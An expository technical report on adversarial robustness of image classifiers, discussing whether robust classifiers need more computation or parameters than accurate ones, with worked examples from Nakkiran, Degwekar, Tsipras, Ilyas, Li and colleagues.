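# Must robust classifiers be more complex than accurate ones?

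## Accuracy, robustness and the complexity of a classifier

A classifier is a function that assigns a label to an input, such as "cat" or "dog" to a photograph. Neural network classifiers reach high accuracy on ordinary inputs, but someone who knows the network can often make it err by changing an input too slightly for a person to notice. The changed input is called an adversarial example. Christian Szegedy and co-authors introduced the term in 2013 for images, about a decade after researchers found the same weakness in spam filters. A robust classifier keeps giving the right answer under every small change of a specified kind.

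Robust classifiers have proved harder to obtain than accurate ones, and there are several competing explanations. One is that a robust classifier must be more complex, meaning that it takes more computation, comes from a richer class of functions, or has more parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). If that is right, no improvement in training will make a small model robust. Another is that the classes in real data are far enough apart for robust classifiers to exist, and that the main problems are training methods and generalization from training examples to new inputs.

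### Standard error and robust error

Let x be an input, written as a list of d numbers such as pixel brightnesses between 0 and 1, and let y be its label. Pairs (x, y) come at random from some distribution. The standard error of a classifier f is the probability that it mislabels a fresh, unaltered input:

standard error = P[ f(x) ≠ y ]

The robust error also depends on a perturbation radius ε, the largest change the adversary may make:

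robust error = P[ there is an x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) ≠ y ]

Since x itself is among the allowed x′, the robust error is never smaller than the standard error, and the two are equal at ε = 0. Accuracy and robust accuracy are one minus the corresponding error. The robust training error is the fraction of training examples for which the classifier errs on some allowed x′, and the robust test error is the robust error on fresh inputs.

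The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of a change. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change in any coordinate. Suppose an image has four pixels, x = (0.60, 0.40, 0.55, 0.50), and a classifier computes the score x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − x₄, answering +1 if the score exceeds 0.2 and −1 otherwise. The score is 0.25, so the answer is +1. The adversary lowers the first and third pixels by 0.03 and raises the other two by 0.03. The new image, x′ = (0.57, 0.43, 0.52, 0.53), has a score of 0.13, so the answer changes to −1. The change measures 0.03 in the ℓ∞ norm and 0.06 in the ℓ2 norm.

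Every pixel adds 0.03 to the fall in the score, so the effect grows with the dimension. A colour photograph of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 coordinates, so the score of a classifier of the same form would move by about 92. Random changes of at most 0.03 per coordinate would mostly cancel and typically move it by about 1. The radius in the example is realistic, since *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) gives 0.031, or about 8/255, as the typical ℓ∞ radius for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes.

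The formula for robust error compares the answer on x′ with the label of the original x, as most theorems on complexity do. An alternative definition compares it with the true label of x′. Gourdeau, Kanade and colleagues (2019), in *On the Hardness of Robust Classification*, set out both definitions and prefer the second, because under the first even a perfect classifier can fail. Suppose the true label is the parity of some bits, that is, whether the number of ones among them is odd. Flipping one of those bits changes the true label, so the true labelling function has a robust error of 1 under the first definition. But they also proved that, under the second, only trivial classes of functions on bit strings are robustly learnable from a polynomial number of examples on every distribution, even against an adversary who flips a single bit. The two definitions agree whenever the true label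 stays the same throughout the ball of radius ε around each input, which is a natural assumption for invisible changes to a photograph.

### Separation and the existence of a robust classifier

Many classifiers compute a real-valued score and use its sign as the predicted label. How robust they are depends on how fast the score can change as the input changes. The Lipschitz constant of a function g is the smallest number L for which |g(x) − g(x′)| ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖ for every pair of inputs, so a small constant means a smooth function. If the score has Lipschitz constant L and equals m at x, no change to x smaller than |m|/L can flip the label.

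That guarantee is useful because computing a network's exact robust accuracy is NP-hard in general, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) notes. Experimenters therefore either run an attack, which gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy because a better attack might fool the network on more inputs, or restrict themselves to functions with a known Lipschitz constant and compute a certified lower bound.

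Now let A be the set of possible inputs with label +1 and B the set with label −1. Their separation is the smallest distance between a point of A and a point of B. If some point of A lies closer than 2ε to some point of B, the midpoint lies within ε of both, and whatever label a classifier gives it will be wrong for one of them. If instead the separation is at least 2ε, a robust classifier exists. Yang and colleagues proved this with a function built from distances to the classes, and Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, give the following version:

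f∗(x) = (dist(x, B) − dist(x, A)) / (dist(x, A) + dist(x, B))

Here dist(x, A) is the distance from x to the nearest point of A. The function equals +1 on A and −1 on B, and varies continuously in between. If x is in A and a perturbed point x′ is at most ε away, then x′ is at most ε from A and at least 2ε − ε = ε from B. The numerator is therefore nonnegative, and the sign is correct unless both distances are exactly ε, which gives f∗ = 0. A separation slightly above 2ε rules out this tie. The same reasoning holds for B, so the robust error at radius ε is zero for any distribution on A and B.

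The Lipschitz constant of f∗ is at most 1/ε. By the triangle inequality, the denominator is at least 2ε everywhere. A small step of length t changes each of the two distances by at most t, so it changes f∗ by at most 2t divided by the denominator, and hence by at most t/ε. For example, on a line, let A be the numbers up to 0, B the numbers from 1 upwards, and ε = 0.5. Between the classes, f∗(x) = 1 − 2x, whose slope has absolute value 2, which equals 1/ε.

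Yang and colleagues also measured gaps wider than 2ε in four image datasets, apart from a few noisy or duplicate images, so real data can meet the condition. But proving that f∗ exists does not show how complex it is. Its formula is short only because it takes A and B as given, and computing dist(x, A) requires knowledge of every possible picture of a cat. A training set does not provide that knowledge, so on any finite sample, the classifier that Yang and colleagues construct differs from the rule that copies the label of the nearest example. Li and colleagues accept that f∗ exists and ask whether a neural network of moderate size can approximate it. A smooth classifier may also need more parameters, especially for data with isoperimetry, a property under which every smooth function is nearly constant on most inputs.

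### Three measures of complexity

Size has several meanings. In computational complexity theory, it is the work needed to evaluate f on an input, measured as the running time of a program or the number of gates in a circuit. Practitioners usually count parameters. A third measure, from learning theory, is the VC dimension, which is defined for a class of functions rather than a single function.

A class of functions shatters a set of m points if its functions produce all 2^m possible labellings of those points with 0 and 1. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. Threshold rules on the number line, which output 1 above some cut-off and 0 below it, have VC dimension 1 because no cut-off gives 1 to the smaller of two points and 0 to the larger. Straight lines in the plane have VC dimension 3.

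A class of classifiers can be high on one of these measures and low on another. A class that contains one function has VC dimension 0, however long that function takes to compute. The class of rules that answer according to the sign of sin(θx) has a single parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension. The measures are more closely linked for neural networks. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) bounds the VC dimension of networks of ReLU units, which output the larger of zero and their input. With W parameters in L layers, the largest possible VC dimension lies between constant multiples of W·L·log(W/L) and W·L·log W. Two networks with the same number of parameters can therefore have very different VC dimensions if one is much deeper.

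A theorem about running time, parameter count or VC dimension does not imply a theorem about either of the others without a further argument. Li and colleagues give such an argument explicitly, and their lower bound on the number of parameters covers any family of models whose VC dimension grows at most polynomially with the parameter count.

### Adversarial training

The usual way to obtain a robust network is adversarial training. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, describe it as two nested problems:

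minimize over θ the average of [ the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ is the network's parameters, δ is the perturbation and L is the loss, which is large when the network confidently gives the wrong label. The inner maximization attacks the current network, usually by projected gradient descent. This method starts at a random point in the allowed region, computes which direction of change in each coordinate raises the loss, moves every coordinate a small step in that direction, moves the point back into the region if it has left, and repeats. The outer minimization is ordinary training on the perturbed inputs. It adjusts θ to lower the loss on them, and then the attack starts again on the next batch.

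The inner problem has many local maxima, so the attack may miss the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points for each of several images and found that the final losses were tightly clustered, without outliers, which suggests that gradient-based attacks rarely miss a much worse perturbation. Their networks reached 89% robust accuracy on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, but only 46% on CIFAR-10. They already remarked that robustness seemed to require more capacity than accuracy does.

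### Why robust classifiers are hard to obtain

In *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, Nakkiran (2019) sorted the possible reasons into three hypotheses. He set aside a fourth, that no robust classifier exists, because people seem to classify images robustly.

Hypothesis A, that learning a robust classifier takes more data, goes back to *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* by Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018). Even under attack, their network classified almost all CIFAR-10 training images correctly, but only 47% of test images. They also analysed a task in which each class is a spherical Gaussian cloud in d dimensions. With suitable parameters, one example is enough to learn a classifier with 1% error on unperturbed inputs, while robustness to ℓ∞ changes of constant size takes on the order of √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor. This bound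 holds for every learning algorithm and every kind of model, so a larger model would not remove the need for more data.

Two results from 2026 limit how much this explanation can account for. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, and Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, proved that if a class of VC dimension v contains a classifier with zero robust error, then a number of examples proportional to v is enough to learn robustly. This holds for any distribution and any allowed perturbations. Ordinary learning also needs a number of examples proportional to v in the worst case. These results are consistent with the Gaussian task, because ordinary learning needs far fewer examples there than in its worst case.

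This saving is possible only if the learner may output a majority vote over many classifiers, even when that vote lies outside the class. Some classes of VC dimension 1 cannot be learned robustly by a learner that must output a classifier from the class. Hanneke and Shaeiri compare the vote to overparameterization, the use of far more parameters than training examples, though they add that no formal equivalence follows. If the comparison is apt, a learner can sometimes avoid needing more data by accepting a more complex classifier.

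Hypothesis B is that there is enough data to learn a robust classifier, but learning it takes too much computation. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, constructed a task that is easy to learn non-robustly and can be learned robustly from few examples given unlimited computing time. Any algorithm that uses the data only through statistical averages, as most common methods do, needs exponentially many queries to learn it robustly. It is doubtful that natural tasks behave like this. Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, showed that if a task has an efficient robust classifier but learning one is infeasible, the task yields a one-way function, the basic ingredient of cryptography. They would be very surprised to find cryptography in image recognition,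 and suggest that for natural tasks researchers may not have found the right algorithm yet. Their proof uses a demanding definition of "infeasible to learn", which somewhat weakens the inference.

Hypothesis C is that a robust classifier must be more complex than an accurate one. Whether it holds depends only on the task. If it does, even a learner with unlimited data and time would find no simple robust classifier, because none exists. This report's question is whether C holds, and for which tasks. More than one hypothesis can be true at once. Nakkiran mentions the possibility that gradient descent is too weak a learner and also settles on networks too simple to be robust, which would fall under both B and C.

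A finer division developed alongside this one. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn listed four possibilities, and *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) added a fifth. Degwekar and colleagues arranged them as five "worlds", in which "efficient" means "in polynomial time".

| World | What holds in it | Nearest hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No robust classifier exists | None (Nakkiran sets it aside) |
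| 2 | Robust classifiers exist, but none is efficient to compute | C |
| 3 | An efficient robust classifier exists, but learning it takes many more examples | A |
| 4 | An efficient one exists and few examples suffice, but training is computationally infeasible | B |
| 5 | Efficient classification and efficient training are both possible | None (the algorithm may be undiscovered) |

World 2 is an extreme case of hypothesis C. If the smallest robust network had a thousand times the parameters of an accurate one, that would support C, but the network would still run in polynomial time and so could exist in World 5.

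Bubeck, Lee and colleagues separated World 2 from World 1 with an example that uses a pseudorandom generator, an efficient procedure that stretches n/2 random bits into n bits that no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. The task is to distinguish the generator's outputs from truly random strings. At most 2^(n/2) of the 2^n strings are outputs, so a random string almost certainly differs from all of them in a sizeable fraction of its bits, which lets an exhaustive search classify robustly. No polynomial-time classifier does noticeably better than guessing, even without an adversary, so the example does not show that robustness requires more computation than accuracy. Showing this requires a task that also has an efficient accurate classifier, and Degwekar and colleagues proved that such tasks exist.

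## The view that robustness can demand far more computation

An accurate classifier may use any pattern that predicts the label, including one that a tiny perturbation erases. A robust classifier cannot use such patterns, and predicting the label from those that remain may be much harder. Nakkiran used this idea to prove hypothesis C for two artificial tasks. The robust classifier is only slightly more complex than the accurate one in the first task, but exponentially more complex in the second.

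### Linear votes and rounding

In Construction 1, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input has n coordinates. Each coordinate independently equals y with probability 0.51 and −y with probability 0.49. The "simple" classifiers are the linear ones, which compute a weighted sum of the coordinates and output its sign. The adversary may change every coordinate by up to ε = 1/2.

A single coordinate predicts the label only slightly better than chance, but a vote over many coordinates is reliable. Suppose n = 40,000 and every coordinate has weight 1. Each product y·xᵢ has mean 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02 (Nakkiran prints 0.01, a slip that only changes constants), so the sum of these products has mean 800 and standard deviation about √40,000 = 200. The vote therefore fails only when the sum falls four standard deviations below its mean, which happens about 3 times in 100,000. But an adversary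 who pushes every coordinate by 1/2 against the label lowers the sum by 20,000, from about 800 to −19,200. Random noise of up to 1/2 per coordinate typically moves the sum by only about 58, so the vote, like real networks, withstands random noise but not adversarial attack.

Choosing other weights does not help. The attack lowers the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, whereas the average score is at most 0.02 times that sum. Once ε exceeds 0.02, the average score after the attack has the wrong sign, and a linear classifier is right only when random variation in the input pushes the score back across zero. A standard concentration inequality limits how often this happens, and at ε = 1/2 it gives every linear classifier a robust error of at least 11%, in any dimension. The bound is loose. A classifier that copies one coordinate has robust and standard errors of 49%.

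The classifier can round each coordinate to −1 or 1, whichever is nearer, before taking the vote. Rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1, so the robust error falls to the standard error, about 3 in 100,000. The rounded vote needs only one extra comparison per coordinate, though it is not a linear classifier.

Nakkiran also proved a trade-off for votes whose weights are all 0 or 1, that is, for plain votes over some k of the coordinates:

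robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1, where γ = (ε − 0.02)² / (2 ln(1/0.49))

The proof combines two bounds. A vote is wrong when all k coordinates disagree with the label, so its standard error is at least 0.49^k. Its chance of being correct under attack is at most exp(−(ε − 0.02)²k/2), which shrinks as k grows. Eliminating k gives the inequality. At ε = 1/2, γ is about 0.16, and a vote with a standard error of 1% must have a robust error of at least 52%. The trade-off does not apply to the rounded vote, so the conflict between accuracy and robustness here comes from the restriction to linear votes.

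### An easy copy of a hard answer

Rounding takes so little computation that Construction 1 gives no reason to think robustness requires much more of it. Construction 2 does, using average-case hardness. A function g from n-bit strings to single bits is average-case hard for a given running time if every algorithm that runs within that time gets g wrong on nearly half of all inputs, barely better than guessing.

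Such functions exist, and a random one will almost always do. A random function g is a table of 2^n coin tosses, one for each string z. Any fixed program should match about half of this table, and the chance that it does noticeably better is so small that it stays small when added up over all programs of size up to 2^(cn), for some small constant c. So for almost every g, no program that runs in less than exponential time does noticeably better than guessing, even if it has a long list of built-in numbers, such as the weights of a neural network.

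Construction 2 draws a random string z and sets

x = (ε·g(z), z), with label y = g(z)

The first coordinate encodes the label as 0 or ε. A classifier that answers 1 when this coordinate is positive makes no errors and needs one comparison. The adversary can set the coordinate to 0, a change of at most ε. The classifier then has only z to work from and must compute g(z) to answer correctly. Every classifier that takes less than exponential time therefore has a robust error of at least 1/2 minus an exponentially small amount. A slow robust classifier ignores the first coordinate, rounds the others to 0 or 1 to recover z, and looks up g(z) in the table, which has about 10^30 entries for n = 100.

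Rounding recovers z only if the adversary's perturbation radius is below 1/2, since at that radius the adversary can move both a 0 and a 1 to 1/2. Nakkiran's informal description wrongly allows any radius below 1.

The formal version is less artificial than this task because no coordinate stands out from the others and the simple classifier also withstands random noise. Nakkiran achieves both by encoding each bit as the gap between two numbers in a pair. In each of n pairs, the first number is uniformly random between 0 and 1, and the second equals the first plus 2ε·g(z), wrapping around from 1 to 0. Another n pairs encode the bits of z as gaps of 0 or 1/2. Each coordinate on its own is uniformly distributed.

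The simple classifier answers 1 if any pair in the first group has a gap of at least 2ε. When g(z) = 1, each gap stays at least that wide under random noise with probability 1/2, so noise almost never shrinks all n gaps below 2ε. An adversary can close them all by raising the first number of each pair by ε and lowering the second by ε. Moves of this size change the gaps in the second group by at most 2ε. Gaps of 0 and 1/2 can still be told apart if that change is below 1/4, which is why the theorem's radius must be below 1/8.

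Nakkiran concedes that such a hard function is unlikely to appear in nature, and suggests a more realistic reading in which g is hard only for the classifiers in use, such as networks of a certain size. This makes the gap smaller, but the mechanism is the same. An "easy but fragile" feature lets the accurate classifier work without solving a problem that the robust one has to solve.

### Protecting the hard problem with a code

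Degwekar and colleagues, including Nakkiran, proved a similar theorem for inputs made of bits, where the adversary flips some of them. Rounding cannot protect z here, because flipping one of its bits produces another valid string with an unrelated value of g. An error-correcting code can protect z by adding redundancy, which lets a decoder restore the original after a limited number of flips. Their code turns n + 1 bits into m bits, with m proportional to n, and its decoder corrects up to m/8 flips, wherever they occur.

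In the task behind their Theorem 2.1, x is a random string and the two classes are

class 0: (0, Encode(x, g(x)))
class 1: (1, Encode(x, 1 − g(x)))

The leading bit, a device from Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn, is the label itself, so a classifier that reads it is perfectly accurate until the adversary sets it to 0. If some fast classifier still did better than guessing, anyone could use it to compute g(x) quickly. They would pick a bit c, encode (x, c), put a 0 in front and run the classifier, and its answer would show whether c equals g(x). Since g is average-case hard, no such classifier exists. With unlimited time, a classifier can decode the message, compute g(x) and compare it with c. This classifier tolerates flips in an eighth of the encoded bits, whereas a single flip defeats every polynomial-time classifier. The same attack works against all of them and is trivial to find.

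Theorem 2.1 needs no cryptographic assumption. Cryptography requires problems that are easy to generate together with their answers but hard to solve, and nobody has proved that any exist. The theorem requires only that g be hard to compute, which the counting argument proves. But because g is hard to compute, no efficient process can produce labelled examples for this task. This weakens the analogy with photographs if we think of the physical processes that produce them as efficient.

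Degwekar and colleagues removed this weakness but relied on an unproved assumption. Their task uses a random table of bits with n rows and 8n columns. An example of class 0 is the sum, modulo 2, of a random selection of the rows. An example of class 1 is such a sum with every bit flipped. Examples are easy to generate, and linear algebra makes them easy to classify accurately. The adversary then flips a random tenth of the bits. Exhaustive search still works, because for almost every table the strings of one class differ from those of the other in more than a fifth of their positions. A fast classifier, however, would have to decode a random linear code under noise, which is assumed to be computationally hard.

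The assumption is that this decoding stays infeasible even with preprocessing. That is, even if someone studies A for an unlimited time and writes down a hint of polynomial length, no efficient algorithm can use the hint to tell noisy codewords from random strings. The assumption must cover preprocessing because a classifier's parameters could contain any useful information about A. An efficient robust classifier would itself be a useful hint, so none exists if the assumption holds. With far fewer flips, related codes give tasks of the kind that Bubeck, Lee and colleagues studied, in which an efficient robust classifier exists but is hard to learn.

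A second variant uses a one-way permutation, a reversible scrambling f that is easy to compute but hard to undo. The sampler picks x and encodes f(x) together with a bit of information about x that is hard to compute from f(x). The sampler can compute the bit easily because it has x, but the classifier would have to recover it from f(x).

The argument also works for dividing lines other than polynomial time. The same construction separates a weaker class of classifiers from a stronger one if g is average-case hard for the weaker class, the stronger class can compute g, and the weaker class can carry out the encoding step. Robustness could therefore require a modestly larger network or a vastly larger one, depending on g. The theorem does not show which g, if any, is present in a natural task.

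### A trade-off in the task itself

Adversarially trained networks usually lose some standard accuracy. Nakkiran argues that this loss may come from searching too narrow a class of classifiers. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had suggested earlier, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), that the task itself may rule out a classifier with both high standard accuracy and high robust accuracy.

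In their example, the first coordinate equals the label y = ±1 with probability 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of the other d coordinates follows a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1. If d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the average of these weak coordinates has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is correct 99.9% of the time. An adversary with an ℓ∞ radius of 2η = 0.06 can shift every mean from 0.03y to −0.03y, after which the sign is correct about 0.1% of the time. The adversary can't flip the sign of the first coordinate, which has magnitude 1, so a classifier that relies on it alone has 95% standard and robust accuracy.

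Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with standard error at most δ has robust accuracy of at most 19δ on this task, so a classifier with 99% standard accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. The factor of 19 is 0.95/0.05, and it comes from inputs on which the first coordinate points to one label and the weak coordinates point to the other. In ordinary data, such conflicts arise 5% of the time, and the weak coordinates are right. Under attack, inputs that look the same arise 95% of the time, and the first coordinate is right. A classifier that follows the weak coordinates on these inputs is therefore correct on ordinary data but wrong under attack.

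No amount of data or computation changes this, because the bound covers every classifier. A rich enough model removes the trade-off in Nakkiran's tasks, but not in the task of Tsipras and colleagues. The gaps between classes that Yang and colleagues measured in image datasets favour Nakkiran's explanation, since a robust classifier always exists when classes are far enough apart, and the classes in the Tsipras example overlap. But they measured distances only between images in those datasets, and the gaps may be smaller once other images of the same classes are included.

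### Fragile features in natural images

Nakkiran's mechanism can explain the behaviour of image classifiers only if natural images contain easy but fragile features and are much harder to classify without them. There is good evidence for the first condition.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f from inputs to real numbers, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. For labels ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

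E[ y·f(x) ] > 0

It is robustly useful if the correlation stays positive when the adversary picks the worst allowed perturbation for each input:

E[ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] > 0

A non-robust feature, in their sense, is useful but not robustly useful. The faint copy in Construction 2 is an extreme example.

To test whether photographs contain such features, they chose a random target class for each CIFAR-10 training image, perturbed the image slightly until an ordinary network assigned it to that class, and relabelled it to match. The new training set looks mislabelled to a person, because a dog with an imperceptible perturbation might carry the label "cat". Yet a fresh network trained only on these images correctly classified 63.3% of the unaltered test images, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for ordinary training. The perturbations must have contained patterns that also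 predict the labels of natural images.

With random relabelling, a perturbation may slightly strengthen some robust features of the target class, so the classifier might still learn from those features. Ilyas and colleagues therefore ran a second version that assigned all images from one class the same other class as their target. Visible features then consistently indicated the wrong class, yet test accuracy was still 43.7%. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, repeated both experiments and obtained 62.0% with random relabelling and 33.4% with the fixed rule.

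The finding extends from everyday photographs to medical images. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) ran the random-relabelling experiment on five collections of medical images. On tissue slides, a network trained on non-robust features alone reached 59% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing. Adversarial training, which discourages networks from using such features, lowered standard accuracy by 2 to 12 percentage points, depending on the collection.

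Some adversarial examples don't work by changing features of this kind. Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool one network but not others trained in the same way, and a network trained on them learns nothing useful about natural images. Crawford and colleagues call these "adversarial bugs" and measured how common they are. They attacked one network and checked whether the perturbed images also changed the outputs of four others, trained identically from different random starting points. Against an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, about 40% of successful attacks at radius 3/255 hardly affected the other four. At the usual 8/255, the share was 0.2%, so bugs matter mainly for very small perturbations.

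Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*. They trained networks on non-robust features by self-supervised methods, which learn from images without labels, and then fitted a linear classifier to what the networks had learned. In the worst case on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 31% of what the same method achieved with the original images, compared with 79% for robust features. They conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. This counts against treating them as part of what makes a picture a picture of a cat, but not against Nakkiran, because the faint copy in Construction 2 is also a shortcut, useful only for predicting the label.

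### How hard the rest of the task is

The second condition has much weaker support. If photographs resembled Construction 2 at full strength, every network of practical size would do no better than guessing once an adversary had erased the fragile features, which on CIFAR-10 would mean a robust accuracy of about 10%. Crawford and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, and measured 61.6% at radius 8/255, against 0.7% for the same network after ordinary training. Mouton and colleagues obtained between 57% and 74% on their medical images at 4/255, using AutoAttack, a strong standard set of attacks. These figures are upper bounds, but they are far above chance. Networks of ordinary size can evidently do much of the robust task, so any part that requires far more computation could only be among the remaining errors.

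Those errors could come from too little data or a poor training method instead of a lack of capacity. One experiment also seemed to show that the robust part of the task is not hard to learn. Ilyas and colleagues built a training set meant to contain only robust features. They altered unrelated images until an adversarially trained network represented them internally much as it represented the original training images. A network trained in the ordinary way on the altered images had good standard accuracy and substantial robust accuracy.

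Crawford and colleagues later repeated this experiment with less encouraging results. Robust accuracy was 42.2% at radius 3/255 but only 2.0% at 8/255. They attribute this to robust features being built from many non-robust ones, so a network trained in the ordinary way on "robust" images can again learn to predict the labels from non-robust features. This fits Nakkiran's account, in which a learner adopts an easy solution whenever one exists, but it does not show how much computation a robust solution needs.

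On a rival account, robust networks would be larger even if the data posed no hard problem. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (Gorton and Lewis, 2025) starts from the hypothesis of superposition, that networks represent more features than they have neurons by letting the features overlap. The overlaps cause little trouble on ordinary inputs, where few features are active at once. An adversary can slightly activate many overlapping features, and their combined interference can change the output. In small artificial networks that had to store 100 features in 20 neurons, adversarial training reduced the overlap. The evidence for ResNet-18, a real image network, is indirect because no method exists for measuring or controlling superposition in it.

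If robustness requires less overlap between features, a robust network of a given size can hold fewer features, and one that keeps them all must be larger. However, the increase would be modest compared with Construction 2. The artificial network would need 100 neurons instead of 20 to store every feature without overlap, five times as many.

### Human vision

Nakkiran took human vision as evidence that robust image classifiers exist. Degwekar and colleagues go further and describe humans as apparently efficient robust classifiers for natural tasks. If they are right, object recognition does not have the exponential gap of Construction 2, because a brain of fixed size can recognize objects robustly, while robust classification in Construction 2 requires an astronomically large table.

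Neither paper measures human robustness, though, and a fair measurement would be difficult. The definition of robust error allows the adversary to know the classifier completely, and nobody knows a person's visual system that well. Most adversarial images target networks, but people can still make some sense of them. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) discusses an experiment in which people guessed which label a computer had given to an adversarial image and did better than chance on most of the images.

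Tsipras and colleagues add that humans are less accurate than machines on some benchmarks, possibly because the machines use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human vision shows that a classifier can be robust at human-level accuracy, but leaves open whether any classifier can be as robust as a person and as accurate as the best machine. The human visual system is also far larger than the networks in these experiments, so its example doesn't rule out that a robust classifier needs many times as many parameters as an accurate one.

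## The view that networks must be exponentially large to be robust on new data

Li and colleagues measure complexity by the number of parameters, whereas Nakkiran and Degwekar and colleagues mainly used computing time. They prove that the number of parameters a robust ReLU network needs can grow exponentially with the input dimension, even on some tasks that a single plane solves without error. They conjecture that this requirement, rather than a flaw in existing training algorithms, explains why real networks have low robust test accuracy.

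Li and colleagues start from the distance-ratio classifier, which exists whenever the classes are at least 2ε apart. Classes separated this way can still be very irregular. For example, if a grid with spacing 2ε fills the unit cube, every labelling of its points gives two classes at least 2ε apart. Their Theorem 3.4 shows that networks able to handle all such classes need exponentially many parameters, even without an adversary. Since networks of moderate size classify ordinary photographs well, photographs must have more structure than separation alone. Li and colleagues therefore added a strong assumption, that a hyperplane (a plane in d dimensions) divides the classes, and asked whether a network of moderate size could then be robust as well.

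### The lower bound

The theorem applies to μ-balanced distributions. A distribution on a set S is μ-balanced if every region of S has at least μ times the probability it would have under the uniform distribution. The uniform distribution has μ = 1. Without this condition, nearly all the probability could be concentrated on a few points, which a small network could memorize.

Theorem 4.3 fixes a separation of 2ε and a perturbation radius of cε, where c is any number between 0 and 1. For every dimension d, there are then two classes in the unit cube, at least 2ε apart and on opposite sides of a hyperplane, such that every ReLU network with at most N parameters has

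robust error ≥ C·μ, where N grows at least as fast as (1/2ε)^((d−1)/6)

on every μ-balanced distribution. C is a constant, and the proof gives C = 1/10. The result holds for both the ℓ∞ and the ℓ2 norm. An accurate classifier for the same classes needs only the d + 1 numbers that define the hyperplane. By Theorem 4.4, an algorithm can find one with standard error β in polynomial time from a number of examples proportional to d/β².

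### A grid on both sides of a plane

The ℓ∞ construction starts with a grid on the hyperplane where the last coordinate equals 1/2. Each of the other d − 1 coordinates takes one of K evenly spaced values, where K is 1/(2ε) rounded down, so the grid has K^(d−1) points. An arbitrary labelling φ assigns +1 or −1 to each grid point. Points labelled +1 move slightly above the hyperplane and points labelled −1 slightly below it, by a distance smaller than the adversary's radius. The two classes are the points above and the points below.

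In an example with d = 2, 2ε = 0.1, a nudge of 0.01 and a radius of 0.04, ten points lie along the line at height 0.5, each just above or just below it. The point (0.3, 0.51) has label +1, and its neighbour (0.4, 0.49) has label −1. The line classifies both correctly, but the adversary can lower the first point to (0.3, 0.49), where the line misclassifies it. The same attack works on every point.

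A robust classifier must output +1 everywhere in the square of points within 0.04 of (0.3, 0.51), and −1 everywhere in the square around (0.4, 0.49). The squares do not overlap, so such a classifier exists, but both cross the line at height 0.5. Along that line, the classifier's output has to change between any two neighbours with different labels. In d dimensions, the line becomes a hyperplane on which the last coordinate is constant, so it can't be used to distinguish the labels. The classifier has to reproduce the label φ of every grid point on that hyperplane, which in effect means memorizing K^(d−1) arbitrary labels.

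The example closely resembles Nakkiran's Construction 2. The last coordinate is a faint copy of the label that the adversary can erase, and the others identify an entry in a patternless table. Inputs with different labels are far apart in Nakkiran's task too, because their strings z differ in at least one bit, although Li and colleagues count his work among results that overlook separation. Nakkiran's argument counts programs of limited length, so it doesn't cover networks whose weights are real numbers, which could in principle hold unlimited information. Li and colleagues' proof covers such weights by using a bound on the VC dimension.

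### Counting labellings

Let n = K^(d−1) be the number of grid points. Suppose that for every labelling φ, some network with at most M parameters has a robust error of at most 10% under the uniform distribution. Different labellings may need networks of different shapes, so the proof uses a single larger network with about M layers of M units each and at most M³ parameters. With suitable weights, many of them zero, this network can reproduce any of the smaller ones.

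If the robust error had to be zero, the larger network would produce all 2^n labellings of the grid points on the hyperplane, so its VC dimension would be at least n. If errors are allowed on a tenth of the points, the argument is longer and uses the growth function, which is the largest number of different labellings that a class of classifiers produces on any m points.

The proof considers subsets containing half of the grid, V = n/2 points. For each φ, the network labels at least 0.9n grid points correctly, and these contain (0.9n choose V) subsets of size V, each with its correct labels. Adding this up over all 2^n labellings counts each labelled subset at most 2^(n−V) times, once for every way of labelling the remaining points. So the network produces at least 2^V · (0.9n choose V) different labelled subsets. Since the grid has only (n choose V) subsets of this size, one of them must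 receive at least

2^V · (0.9n choose V) / (n choose V) ≥ 1.6^V

different labellings. But a class of VC dimension v can give V points at most (eV/v)^v labellings, where e ≈ 2.718. For v = V/10, this is about 1.39^V, which is too few, so v must exceed V/10 = n/20. On a grid of 100 points, for example, some 50 points receive at least 16 billion labellings, whereas a class of VC dimension 5 could produce at most about 15 million.

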